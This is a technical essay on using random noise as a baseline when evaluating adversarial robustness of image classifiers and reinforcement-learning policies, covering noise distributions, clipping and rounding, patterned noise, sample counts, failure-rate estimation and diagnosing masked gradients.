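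In high dimensions, it hardly matters whether noise is drawn uniformly from a ball or from its surface. The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the share of uniform draws that fall within a fraction t of the radius is t^d. For d = 3,072, about 95% of draws lie in the outermost 0.1% of the radius, and only about 4 in 100 trillion fall within 99% of the radius. The choice matters more with ten input dimensions, where the average draw from the ball is only 91% as long as one from the surface.

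The same volume argument applies to the cube, where nearly every uniform draw lies close to a face. Every point on the surface of a Euclidean ball is at distance R from the centre, but on the surface of a cube the distance ranges from ε at the middle of a face to ε√d at a corner. A typical uniform draw from the cube lies at 58% of the distance to a corner.

Gaussian noise is also close to the surface without rescaling if each coordinate has a standard deviation of R/√d. Its length varies by about 1.3% for a CIFAR-10 image, but nearly half of the draws slightly exceed the budget. Rescaling each draw to length R corrects this with almost no extra computation.

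Random noise should match the attack's norm first, and then its length. A Euclidean ball whose radius is the ε of a maximum-norm attack is far too small. In the running example, the ball has a radius of 0.031 and the boundary is 0.087 away, so no draw from the ball can reach the boundary. Noise drawn from a ball of radius ε√d has the right length, but it breaks the attack's limit because about a third of its coordinate changes exceed ε.

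Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.blended_noise* (2019) implements another kind of random noise, with no budget. It generates up to 1,000 images of pure noise, stopping when the network misclassifies one, then blends that image into the original in up to 10,000 small steps until the network's answer changes. If it finds a misclassified noise image, it always succeeds, because the final blend is the noise image itself. The result measures how much blending a network tolerates and isn't comparable with an attack success rate at a fixed ε.

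### Clipping to valid pixel values

Noise can push pixel values below 0 or above 1, and clipping them back into that range shortens the perturbation. A black pixel, with value 0, loses every negative change, which on average halves its squared change for both uniform and sign noise. If a share s of an image's pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and the rest are far from both, clipping multiplies the perturbation's length by about √(1 − s/2).

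Suppose that 80% of the pixels of an MNIST digit are at 0. At ε = 0.3, the default in CleverHans, clipping reduces the L2 norm of sign noise from 8.4 to about 6.5. Clipping also brightens the background, because it removes the negative changes to black pixels and keeps the positive ones. The average increase for a black pixel is ε/2 with sign noise and ε/4 with uniform noise. If the network reacts to a brighter background, the error rate includes that reaction as well as the effect of random changes.

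Clipping to the valid pixel range shortens both random noise and an attack's perturbation when they would darken a pixel that is already black, so a fair comparison clips both. CleverHans clips its noise only if the user supplies the limits. Without them, the baseline tests the network on images with pixel values outside the valid range.

Instead of clipping uniform noise, one can draw each pixel's value from the valid part of its interval. A black pixel then changes by between 0 and ε, and its mean squared change is twice as large as with clipping. For sign noise the two methods are equivalent, because clipping already moves each pixel to one end of its valid interval.

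In the Euclidean norm, noise can regain the lost length by growing elsewhere. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, showed how to find the right scale directly:

1. For each coordinate, calculate the scale at which the noise would reach 0 or 1. Beyond that scale, the coordinate contributes a constant amount to the squared length.
2. Sort the coordinates by this scale.
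3. Go through the sorted list and add up the squared length after clipping. Between neighbouring entries it is a straight-line function of the squared scale.
4. Stop at the segment that contains the squared budget and solve for the scale.

For the digit with 80% black pixels, the noise has to be scaled up by a factor of about 1.29 before clipping to have the intended length afterwards, provided no other pixels reach a limit. Foolbox originally used a binary search to find this factor and later adopted the exact method. Rescaling doesn't help in the maximum norm, where each coordinate has its own limit, so a larger change in one can't make up for a smaller change in another.

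### Rounding to whole colour steps

Image files with 8 bits per colour value store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so noise saved in such a file must change values by whole steps. Sign noise at ε = 8/255 already does, because it changes each value by 8 steps. At ε = 0.01, or 2.55 steps, rounding turns every change into 3 steps, which exceeds the budget. If ε is below half a step, rounding removes the noise.

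Rounding uniform noise to the nearest step makes it only 0.4% longer at an ordinary budget of ε = 8/255, but 22% longer at ε = 1/255. Drawing whole numbers from −8 to 8 with equal probability instead makes the noise 6% longer than the continuous version.

Many programs cut off the fraction when they convert numbers to integers, which is a worse mistake than rounding because it lowers every noisy pixel by half a step on average. If every weight in the running example is 1, the margin is 1,229 steps and this shift alone lowers the score by 1,536, so nearly nine draws in ten cause an error. Weights with mixed signs would cancel most of the shift, but a network that is sensitive to brightness could still appear vulnerable to noise because of the conversion error.

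### Noise with a pattern

Unlike all the distributions so far, which treat each coordinate independently of its neighbours, Perlin noise changes nearby pixels by similar amounts. It is a computer graphics technique for drawing natural-looking textures, and it works by placing random gradient vectors on a grid and interpolating smoothly between them.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, compared Perlin noise with unstructured noise in a public competition between attacks and defended networks. The colour images were 64 × 64 pixels and belonged to 200 classes. They could query the network up to 1,000 times per image. For the unstructured noise, they drew points on a Euclidean sphere around the image and used a binary search to shrink the sphere whenever a point caused an error. They then repeated the procedure with Perlin patterns scaled to the same length.

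Against the five best defences, the median distance to an error was 11.15 with Gaussian directions and 4.28 with Perlin patterns, which is 62% shorter (the paper gives 63%). These distances correspond to typical changes of about 10% and 4% of the pixel range. The Perlin version was meant as a dummy entry but reached the top ten among untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts as a success.

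A result by Franceschi and colleagues helps explain how a pattern can matter this much. For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled to an average squared length of 1, the noise has to exceed the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of about

‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂

up to constants. Independent noise gives √d, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Now suppose that the noise uses only 5% of all directions, but that these contain half of the squared length of w. The factor drops to about 18. If the 5% were chosen at random, they would contain only about 5% of the squared length and the factor would still be 55. So a pattern helps only if it favours directions to which the network is unusually sensitive.

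*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) reports a larger comparison in the maximum norm, at ε = 16/255. It used two kinds of patterned noise: Perlin noise, passed through a sine function to form sharp bands, and Gabor noise, which adds up copies of a small striped patch at random positions. Four parameters control each kind, including the width of the bands or stripes.

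Their baseline was sign noise, which they call "uniform random noise". They chose it because a larger perturbation seemed more likely to cause an error. They tested 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 10,000 draws of sign noise and 1,000 patterns of every other kind of noise. The table gives the share of images that a network misclassified under at least one draw, including those it already got wrong without noise.

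| Network | Perlin noise | Gabor noise | Sign noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 57.1% | 29.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 96.2% | 55.7% | 25.9% |
| Inception v3 | 93.6% | 89.2% | 46.8% | 22.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 87.0% | 81.1% | 38.7% | 20.1% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 79.4% | 72.7% | 37.5% | 20.1% |

Perlin noise caused more errors than sign noise with a tenth as many draws. On Inception v3, the best Perlin pattern raised the error rate from 22.3% to 73.2%, while the best of 10,000 draws of sign noise raised it to 27.9%. The median Perlin pattern raised it to 57.7%, and the median draw of sign noise raised it to 27.0%. Size can't explain Perlin noise's advantage, since sign noise has the greatest Euclidean length possible within the budget.

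These networks date from 2014 to 2017, so the percentages don't necessarily apply to newer ones. Co and colleagues also point out that slowly varying patterns are easier to see than fine-grained ones of the same norm, so two kinds of noise with the same budget can differ in how much they disturb a picture for a human viewer.

### Is patterned noise a baseline or an attack?

Co and colleagues present their method as an attack, and the way they chose its noise patterns supports that description. They chose these patterns because the patterns resemble universal perturbations that other researchers had computed from the weights of trained networks. The early layers of image networks also contain filters that look like Gabor patches. The method therefore relies on knowledge of such networks even before it draws a random sample. Brunner and colleagues likewise attribute the gain from Perlin noise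 to domain knowledge.

On the other hand, Co and colleagues drew the patterns in the table without any information from the network under test, such as gradients or scores, and they suggest patterned noise as a standard test for machine-learning services. Independent noise also involves an assumption, that neighbouring pixels are unrelated, which is rarely true in photographs. The word "attack" does little to distinguish attacks from random noise, since Rauber and Bethge apply it even to plain Gaussian noise.

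Perlin noise counts as a random-noise baseline under the definition used here if its parameters are drawn without using the network's outputs. A second method by Co and colleagues doesn't count, because it uses those outputs to tune the patterns with Bayesian optimisation. Perlin noise is a poor control for the size of a perturbation because its directions already favour errors in image networks, so sign noise is better for that purpose. Perlin noise is more useful as a baseline for an attack to beat, since it is much harder to outperform than sign noise and takes little more computation to generate. A hypothetical attack that fooled Inception v3 on 60% of the same photographs would comfortably beat sign noise but fall more than 30 percentage points short of Perlin noise.

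## How many random draws are enough, and what does finding no error show?

No number of random draws can prove that an input has no adversarial example nearby. If N draws cause no error, the experimenter can only conclude that p, the chance that one draw causes an error, is probably below about 3/N. The right N depends on whether the baseline is meant to compete with an attack, check it, or measure p.

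### One draw or the best of many

If the draws are independent, the chance that none of them causes an error is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance of at least one error is 63%. The same noise on the same network can therefore give a baseline of 0.1% or 63%, depending on whether the experimenter reports the rate for one draw or for the best of 1,000. An attack with a 70% success rate looks far better than noise against the 0.1% baseline but only slightly better against the 63%, which is the figure to compare it with. With 10,000 draws, the baseline would be above 99.9%, so a best-of-N rate means little unless the paper also gives N.

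The average error rate for a single draw does not determine the best-of-N rate, because p varies between inputs. Suppose the average is 0.1%. If every input has p = 0.001, then 1,000 draws cause an error on 63% of inputs. If one input in a thousand fails on every draw and the others never fail, the share stays at 0.1% for any number of draws.

Real networks fall between these extremes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) estimated p for every CIFAR-10 test image, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate and a network trained on noise. About 40% of the images had a p of at least 0.001. With 1,000 draws per image, at least a quarter of the test images should therefore fail at least once.

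### What no errors in N draws rules out

Suppose that N draws cause no error. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set the chance of this outcome to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

If N random draws produce no errors, an experimenter can say with 95% confidence that p, the probability that a random draw causes an error, is below 3/N. After 10,000 draws, that limit is 3 in 10,000. If p were any larger, a run without errors would happen less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/N.

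This limit applies to one input. If 100 inputs each produce no errors in 10,000 draws, their average p is below 3 in a million, but any one of them could still have a p a hundred times as large. A limit that covers every input at once is looser: if 1,000 inputs produce no errors in N draws each, one can be 95% confident that every p is below about 10/N.

None of these limits rules out adversarial examples, because p measures how much of the noise distribution lies in the region of errors, and an attack needs only one point in that region. In the running example, an attack succeeds easily, but p is only 8 in 10 million for uniform noise, so 100,000 draws have only about an 8% chance of finding an error. A 95% chance would require 3.8 million draws.

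Larger images need more draws, because p falls exponentially with dimension at a fixed relative margin. The equal-weight ImageNet photograph with a margin of only 1% would need about 330 billion uniform draws for the same 95% chance, which would take about a year at 10,000 images per second.

Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about testing in general. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials. They add that the failure of a powerful attack is strong evidence that random disturbances won't cause errors either, but finding no errors with random disturbances is not strong evidence that a powerful attack would fail.

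### What the published recommendations can detect

Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 draws. The checklist of Carlini and colleagues suggests at least 10,000, but its accompanying text recommends a few hundred thousand on about a hundred inputs. The table shows what can be achieved with each of these numbers of draws, taking "a few hundred thousand" as 300,000, and with the 2,000 that Sutton and colleagues used. The last two columns give the chance of finding an error in the running example.

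| Draws per input | Source of the number | Limit on p if no draw causes an error | Uniform noise | Sign noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Sutton and colleagues | 0.15% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | Carlini and colleagues, checklist | 0.03% | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | Athalye and colleagues | 0.003% | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 300,000 | Carlini and colleagues, text | 0.001% | 21% | over 99.9% |

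Switching from uniform to sign noise helps far more here than making 150 times as many draws. More draws help little because the tail of the normal distribution falls steeply. In the equal-weight example, 1,000 uniform draws have an even chance of finding an error if the margin is 3.3% of the attack's reach. A million draws, which take a thousand times as much computation, raise that margin only to 5.0%.

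The two recommendations by Carlini and colleagues suit different aims. Making 10,000 draws for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 100 million passes through the network and gives a baseline for the whole test set. Making 300,000 draws for each of 100 images takes 30 million passes and can reveal rarer errors, but on fewer images. By the same calculation as for draws, a random sample of 100 images has a 95% chance of including at least one image of a given kind only if that kind makes up at least about 3% of the test set.

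The draws recommended in the text are for the search that moves to smaller distances after each error. Larger noise causes errors more often, so this search usually finds an error early and then measures how close to the image random sampling can find one. In high dimensions, however, a uniform draw that causes an error is barely closer to the image than the previous limit. If each new limit is the distance of the last error, halving the distance for a CIFAR-10 image takes about 2,100 errors. Drawing the distance separately from the direction, or running a binary search along each direction that causes an error, is much faster.

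### Matching the draws to the attack's effort

A random-noise baseline should get about the same resources as the attack it is compared with. For an attack that sees only the network's outputs, the main limit is usually the number of queries, and each random draw uses one. Carlini and colleagues note that such attacks often need more than 100,000 queries per image. Random sampling should then get the same number. The fairest comparison plots both success rates against the number of queries used, because an attack that succeeds after 500 queries is useful even if noise also succeeds after 100,000.

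For a gradient attack, the resource is computation. A gradient step runs the network forward, then works backwards through the layers to the input. In a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of that matrix, which takes about the same amount of arithmetic. One step takes about as much computation as two forward passes, or about three if the program also computes gradients for the weights, which the attack doesn't need. The step also has to keep the network's intermediate results in memory.

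*Geometry Is Not Robustness* runs the attack for 20 steps from each of three random starts, which requires 60 gradients per image. This takes about as much computation as 120 to 180 random draws. In the running example, 120 draws of sign noise find an error 29% of the time, and 120 uniform draws find one about once in 10,000 attempts. For the same amount of computation, the draws finish sooner than the attack, because a computer can process them all in parallel, whereas each gradient step depends on the one before.

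When the baseline serves as a check on the attack, the experimenter should make as many random draws as possible, even if they take more computation than the attack, because any error that noise finds and the attack misses is evidence of a problem. The attack also needs enough steps to do its best. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks with full access to the model generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, though attacks on some defences have needed a million. They test for convergence by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. This test doesn't work for noise, whose success rate can stay flat over many doublings because p is too small for the draws to reveal.

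### Estimating a failure rate that is too small to sample

Blind sampling is a slow way to measure a small p. Estimating p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/p draws, or 125 million in the running example. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) instead used multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The technique dates from a 1951 study of particles passing through matter.

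The method needs a number s(x) that shows how close an input is to an error. For a classifier, s is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so an error occurs when s reaches 0. In the version by Webb and colleagues, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a population of, say, 10,000 noisy copies of the image and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the population reaches. If that level would be above 0, use 0.
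3. Record the share of the population at or above the level, which is normally 10%.
4. Discard the copies below the level, and duplicate survivors at random until the population is back to 10,000.
5. Move every copy many times by small random steps. With uniform noise, accept a step only if the copy stays inside the epsilon ball and at or above the level. This spreads the duplicates out.
6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches 0.

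The estimate of p is the product of the recorded shares:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance that a copy reaches a level, given that it has reached the previous one. In the running example, p is about 10⁻⁶·¹, so the procedure would pass through six levels with factors of 10% and a final level with a factor of about 80%. If no errors exist, the levels would keep approaching 0 without reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop when the product of the factors so far falls below a chosen minimum, and report p as zero.

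With 10,000 copies and 1,000 moves per level, each level takes about 10 million passes through the network. When p is 8 in 10 million, splitting needs only about half as many passes as blind sampling. But the saving is larger for smaller p, because the number of passes grows with the number of zeros in p for splitting and with 1/p for blind sampling. For a p of 10⁻²⁰, splitting takes about 200 million passes and blind sampling would take 10²².

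Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already formally proved, for each of 500 statements about this network, whether any input violates it. Splitting found a violation for all 172 statements that have one, while blind sampling missed the 8 whose violations are rarest, despite making 10 billion draws. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328 statements. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with blind sampling. The missed cases show that errors can be extremely rare even when a network has only six inputs.

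On ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, the estimates agreed with those from 5 billion blind draws wherever errors were common enough for blind sampling to find them. The CIFAR-10 images needed more moves per level for the same accuracy. The method also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, where a run took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for 5 million blind draws.

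Webb and colleagues also tracked p on 50 MNIST images while training a network to be provably robust at budgets of up to ε = 0.1. The training reduced p at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.3 p began to rise again after about 20 rounds. They could track p down to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which no feasible number of blind draws could distinguish from zero.

By the definitions used here, splitting is closer to random search than to blind sampling, because the network's scores decide which copies survive. It estimates how often blind sampling would succeed, but it is not a random-noise baseline. Its small steps can also miss a region of errors if the scores don't rise on the way there. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that splitting may miss adversarial examples whose total probability is zero or below the chosen minimum.

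### From an error rate to the nearest error

When noise does cause errors, its error rate gives some indication of how far away the nearest one is. Ford and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an image and call the resulting error rate μ. If the boundary is flat, the distance from the image to the nearest error is

distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so if noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors on 1% of draws, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical draw of this noise for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

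The formula measures the distance from the original image only if the boundary is flat. For a region of errors of any shape, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to prove a weaker result, that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example, this distance is 0.23, but it is measured from the noisy copies, which are about 5.54 from the original image.

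These two distances can be very different. Imagine a classifier that is right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond that. About 1% of draws with σ = 0.1 are longer than 5.71, so μ is 1% and most noisy copies are close to an error. Yet the original image is 5.71 away from the nearest error, not 0.23.

Measurements suggest that real boundaries are much more like the flat case. For each test image, Ford and colleagues estimated the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They tested ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and ordinary and noise-trained ImageNet networks. Most of the distances they found were close to those predicted by the flat-boundary formula. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

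Predictions for single images can still be poor. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class was allowed, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, across a boundary that the noise had not revealed.

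A clearer exception is an adversarially trained MNIST network that withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary one but was less accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 (78.2% against 96.9%). Ford and colleagues explain that this network in effect rounds each pixel to black or white, which makes its response highly nonlinear.

The formula also shows that a run without errors reveals little about distance. If 100,000 Gaussian draws with σ = 0.1 cause no error, μ is probably below 3 in 100,000. With a flat boundary, the nearest error is then at least 0.40 away. Ten times as many error-free draws would raise this minimum to only 0.45. If the boundary might not be flat, there is no such minimum, because a thin spike of errors could come much closer to the image and almost never contain a random draw.

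### A low failure rate as a goal in itself

Some researchers treat p as the quantity that matters, rather than as a poor substitute for an attack. Webb and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Its vision network will probably make some errors, so the car's manufacturer needs to know whether they are rare enough for the car to be safe, and a search that finds one error doesn't show that.

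Robey, Chamon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. They argue that this loss comes from guarding against a few very rare perturbations. In their alternative, an input counts as robust if p is no larger than a tolerance ρ, and they train the network to minimise the share of inputs whose p exceeds ρ. They report that, with ρ at 1%, their method beat every alternative they tested on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points.

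Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks for a later benchmark, *PRBench*, and found, by contrast, that adversarial training usually reduced p more than methods designed for that purpose. They also found that the code of Robey and colleagues appeared to include images that the network misclassified even without noise. *PRBench* excludes such images from its calculation. The table gives its results for one type of CIFAR-10 network. The noise columns show the average share of draws for which a correctly classified image remains correctly classified. The last column shows accuracy on all test images under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

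| Training | Accuracy without noise | Uniform noise, ε = 0.03 | Uniform noise, ε = 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0% |
| On projected gradient descent | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate training methods for random noise may have little practical use. However, their noise figures exclude the images that each network misclassifies without noise, and adversarial training produces many more of these. Multiplying each figure by the network's accuracy without noise gives a rough accuracy for all test images. At ε = 0.03, the network trained on noise classifies about 93% of noisy images correctly, and the adversarially trained one about 84%. At ε = 0.12, the adversarially trained network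 does better, with about 80% compared with 66%. Someone who expects only small random disturbances would therefore do better with the network trained on noise.

The usual objection to a low p as a goal is that an adversary doesn't draw at random. The ordinary network in the table withstands 97.64% of random draws at ε = 0.03 but no attacks. Webb and colleagues accept this objection and say that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are. A low p is therefore a sensible goal for errors that arise by chance, but it doesn't protect against someone who can search for them.

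Even for chance errors, p depends on the assumed noise, and real disturbances may not be uniform or independent between pixels. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives a conservative estimate of risk when the distribution of perturbations is unknown. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) extends the approach beyond counting wrong classes. It proposes a measure that uses only a network's inputs and outputs to estimate a probable upper limit on its mean squared error under a given amount of noise.

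The tolerance ρ must also reflect how often a network will face new noise. An image with p = 1% passes a test with ρ = 1%, but 300 independent draws have a 95% chance of causing at least one error on it. In Zhang and colleagues' results at ε = 0.03, about 10% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly had a p above 1%, compared with 2% for the adversarially trained network. An attacker limited to random noise would need only a few hundred attempts per image to succeed on nearly all the images with p above 1%.

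## What does it mean when random noise does as well as a gradient attack?

When random noise does as well as a gradient attack, it usually means the attack isn't working, because a working attack nearly always finds more errors than noise of the same size. A working attack can also tie with noise if the budget is so large that almost any change causes an error, or if the model is so fragile that noise alone causes errors.

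### Why errors found by noise point to masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues expect random sampling to find no adversarial examples in an epsilon ball where gradient attacks find none. An attack that searches the ball for the highest loss should reach a loss at least as high as any random point's. A misclassified point normally has a high loss, so if random sampling finds one and the attack doesn't, the attack has failed to reach the maximum.

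Gradient masking is a common reason that random noise does as well as a gradient attack. For example, thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s, one for each of a set of thresholds, with a 1 wherever the pixel exceeds the threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six 1s followed by four 0s. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But sign noise at ε = 8/255 moves nearly a third of the pixels across a threshold if their values are evenly spread, so it can cause errors that the gradient doesn't indicate.

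Athalye and colleagues call a missing or incorrect gradient "shattered". Gradients can also be stochastic if the model makes random choices on each run, because one gradient then reflects only one set of choices. In very long computations, gradients can vanish or explode, becoming too small or too large to use.

All of these problems appeared among the nine defences they examined in 2018. The table shows the accuracy that remained under their attacks. The budgets differ between rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

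| Defence | Images | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
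| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The attack on thermometer encoding ran the network forwards with the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding rose gradually instead of in steps. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% at ε = 0.031. The attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

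Thermometer encoding showed signs of a masked gradient when a transfer attack, which takes adversarial examples made for one network and tries them on another, did better than the original gradient attack. The transferred examples reduced accuracy to 67%, while the gradient attack left it at 80% despite having full access to the model. Random noise is one of several methods that can expose a masked gradient, and among the weakest.

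These results are historical, but the 47% for adversarial training is close to the 46% that *PRBench* measured in 2025.

### Telling the explanations apart

Masking is only one of five common explanations for a tie. Each one leads to a different observation:

| Explanation | What the results look like | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Masked gradients | Noise, transfer attacks or gradient-free attacks find errors that the gradient attack misses | A smooth substitute for the part that hides the gradient makes the attack succeed |
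| Faulty or unconverged attack | The attack also fails on a model with known errors, or its success is still rising at the last step | A corrected or longer attack succeeds on the same model |
| Wrong objective | The attack improves the quantity it optimises, but few errors follow | A gradient attack with a different objective succeeds |
| Budget too large | Both methods succeed on nearly every input, and people can't recognise the images either | The attack pulls ahead at a smaller ε |
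| Fragile model | Noise causes many errors on images that people still recognise | Single random draws often cause errors, including at a smaller ε |

The first three explanations mean that the model is weaker than the attack suggests. In the last two, the attack may be working perfectly.

An experimenter can start with the inputs on which noise succeeds and the attack fails, and rerun the attack from the random point that caused the error. If the attack moves to a point that the model classifies correctly, it is following a bad gradient or optimising the wrong quantity. If it stays among the errors, the gradient is useful there, and the original run probably needed more steps or more starting points. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points have been effective.

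They also recommend plotting the loss at every step for a single input. The loss being minimised should mostly fall, and if it jumps around, a smaller step size may help. Another test is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An unlimited attack can always turn the image into one from another class, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty.

This test can't distinguish masking from a programming error, because either can make an unlimited attack fail. Running the same code on an undefended network helps tell them apart. If the attack fails there too, the code or its settings are probably at fault, and if it succeeds, something in the defence is interfering with the attack.

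With a very large perturbation budget ε, even a working attack does no better than random noise. Carlini and colleagues note that changes of up to 0.2 in the maximum norm make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Plotting the success rates of the attack and the noise against ε shows where they meet.

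The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *PRBench* is an example of a fragile model. Uniform noise at ε = 0.12 changed its prediction on more than half of all draws, even though that budget is well below 0.2. With several draws per image, noise would come close to a perfect success rate, so even a strong gradient attack could do little better.

If neither method finds an error, the tie contains almost no information.

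### When the attack optimises the wrong quantity

Some attacks on reinforcement learning follow a good gradient and still get a poor result. In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy observes the state of its surroundings and chooses actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. An attacker can alter what the policy observes without changing the true state.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the one behind *PRBench*) tested such attacks on simulated robots. An observation is a list of 4 to 376 numbers, and an attack may change each number by at most ε after rescaling. Training also produces a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. The usual gradient attack uses the critic's gradient to lower that prediction.

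The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes for three ordinary policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A lower reward means a more damaging perturbation. The last two rows show the group's own gradient attacks, one that changes the policy's action as much as possible and one that follows a critic trained for the attack.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
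| No perturbation | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Usual critic attack | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Largest change in action | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Specially trained critic | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

The usual critic attack clearly beat noise on Hopper. On Walker2d, noise did slightly more damage, but the difference of 109 is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. On Humanoid, neither noise nor the critic attack lowered the average reward below its unperturbed level. The last two attacks, however, show that the Humanoid policy was far from robust.

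Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to resist altered observations, using two versions of their method in each of the three environments. Noise did more damage than the critic attack on four of these six policies. Among those four, the gap was largest for a Hopper policy, where noise lowered the reward from 3,523 to 3,080 but the reward under the critic attack was 3,666. This gap is more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The attack with the specially trained critic cut the same policy's reward to 1,403.

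Zhang and colleagues explain that the usual attack has the wrong objective. A PPO critic estimates V(s), the reward to expect from a state s. The attack searches for a false observation ŝ with a low V(ŝ), which is an observation that looks like a bad situation. But the robot is still in its true state s₀, and what matters is how well the policy's response to ŝ works there. If Q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and π(ŝ) is the action that the policy chooses after observing ŝ, the attack should minimise

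Q(s₀, π(ŝ))

If an attack makes an upright walking robot observe that it is starting to tip, the robot may respond with a small correction that does no harm. The attack has then produced the intended observation without causing a fall.

Another training method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), gives a more direct comparison because its critic estimates Q. Earlier attack code had evaluated Q at the false state instead of the true one, and Zhang and colleagues corrected this. The corrected attack usually beat noise:

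| | Ant | Hopper | Inverted pendulum | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 111 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| No perturbation | 1,487 | 3,302 | 1,000 | −4.4 | 1,870 |
| Random noise | 1,473 | 3,086 | 1,000 | −8.7 | 1,828 |
| Corrected critic attack | 187 | 2,504 | 1,000 | −24.4 | 1,301 |
| Strongest attack tried | 142 | 606 | 92 | −27.9 | 790 |

The critic attack did more damage than noise in four of the five environments, though the difference on Walker2d is only about two standard errors. On the inverted pendulum, both left the reward at its maximum of 1,000. The policy was still vulnerable, since the attack with the specially trained critic reduced the reward to 92.

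An attack with the correct objective can still do little better than random noise if its critic estimates that objective badly. Zhang and colleagues trained new critics for their attack, with and without a penalty for large jumps in Q after small changes in the action. On the ordinary PPO policy for Hopper, the attack reduced the reward to 779 with the penalty but only to 2,757 without it, close to the 2,915 from random noise. On Humanoid, however, the attack did more damage without the penalty, reducing the reward to 716 compared with 1,036 with it.

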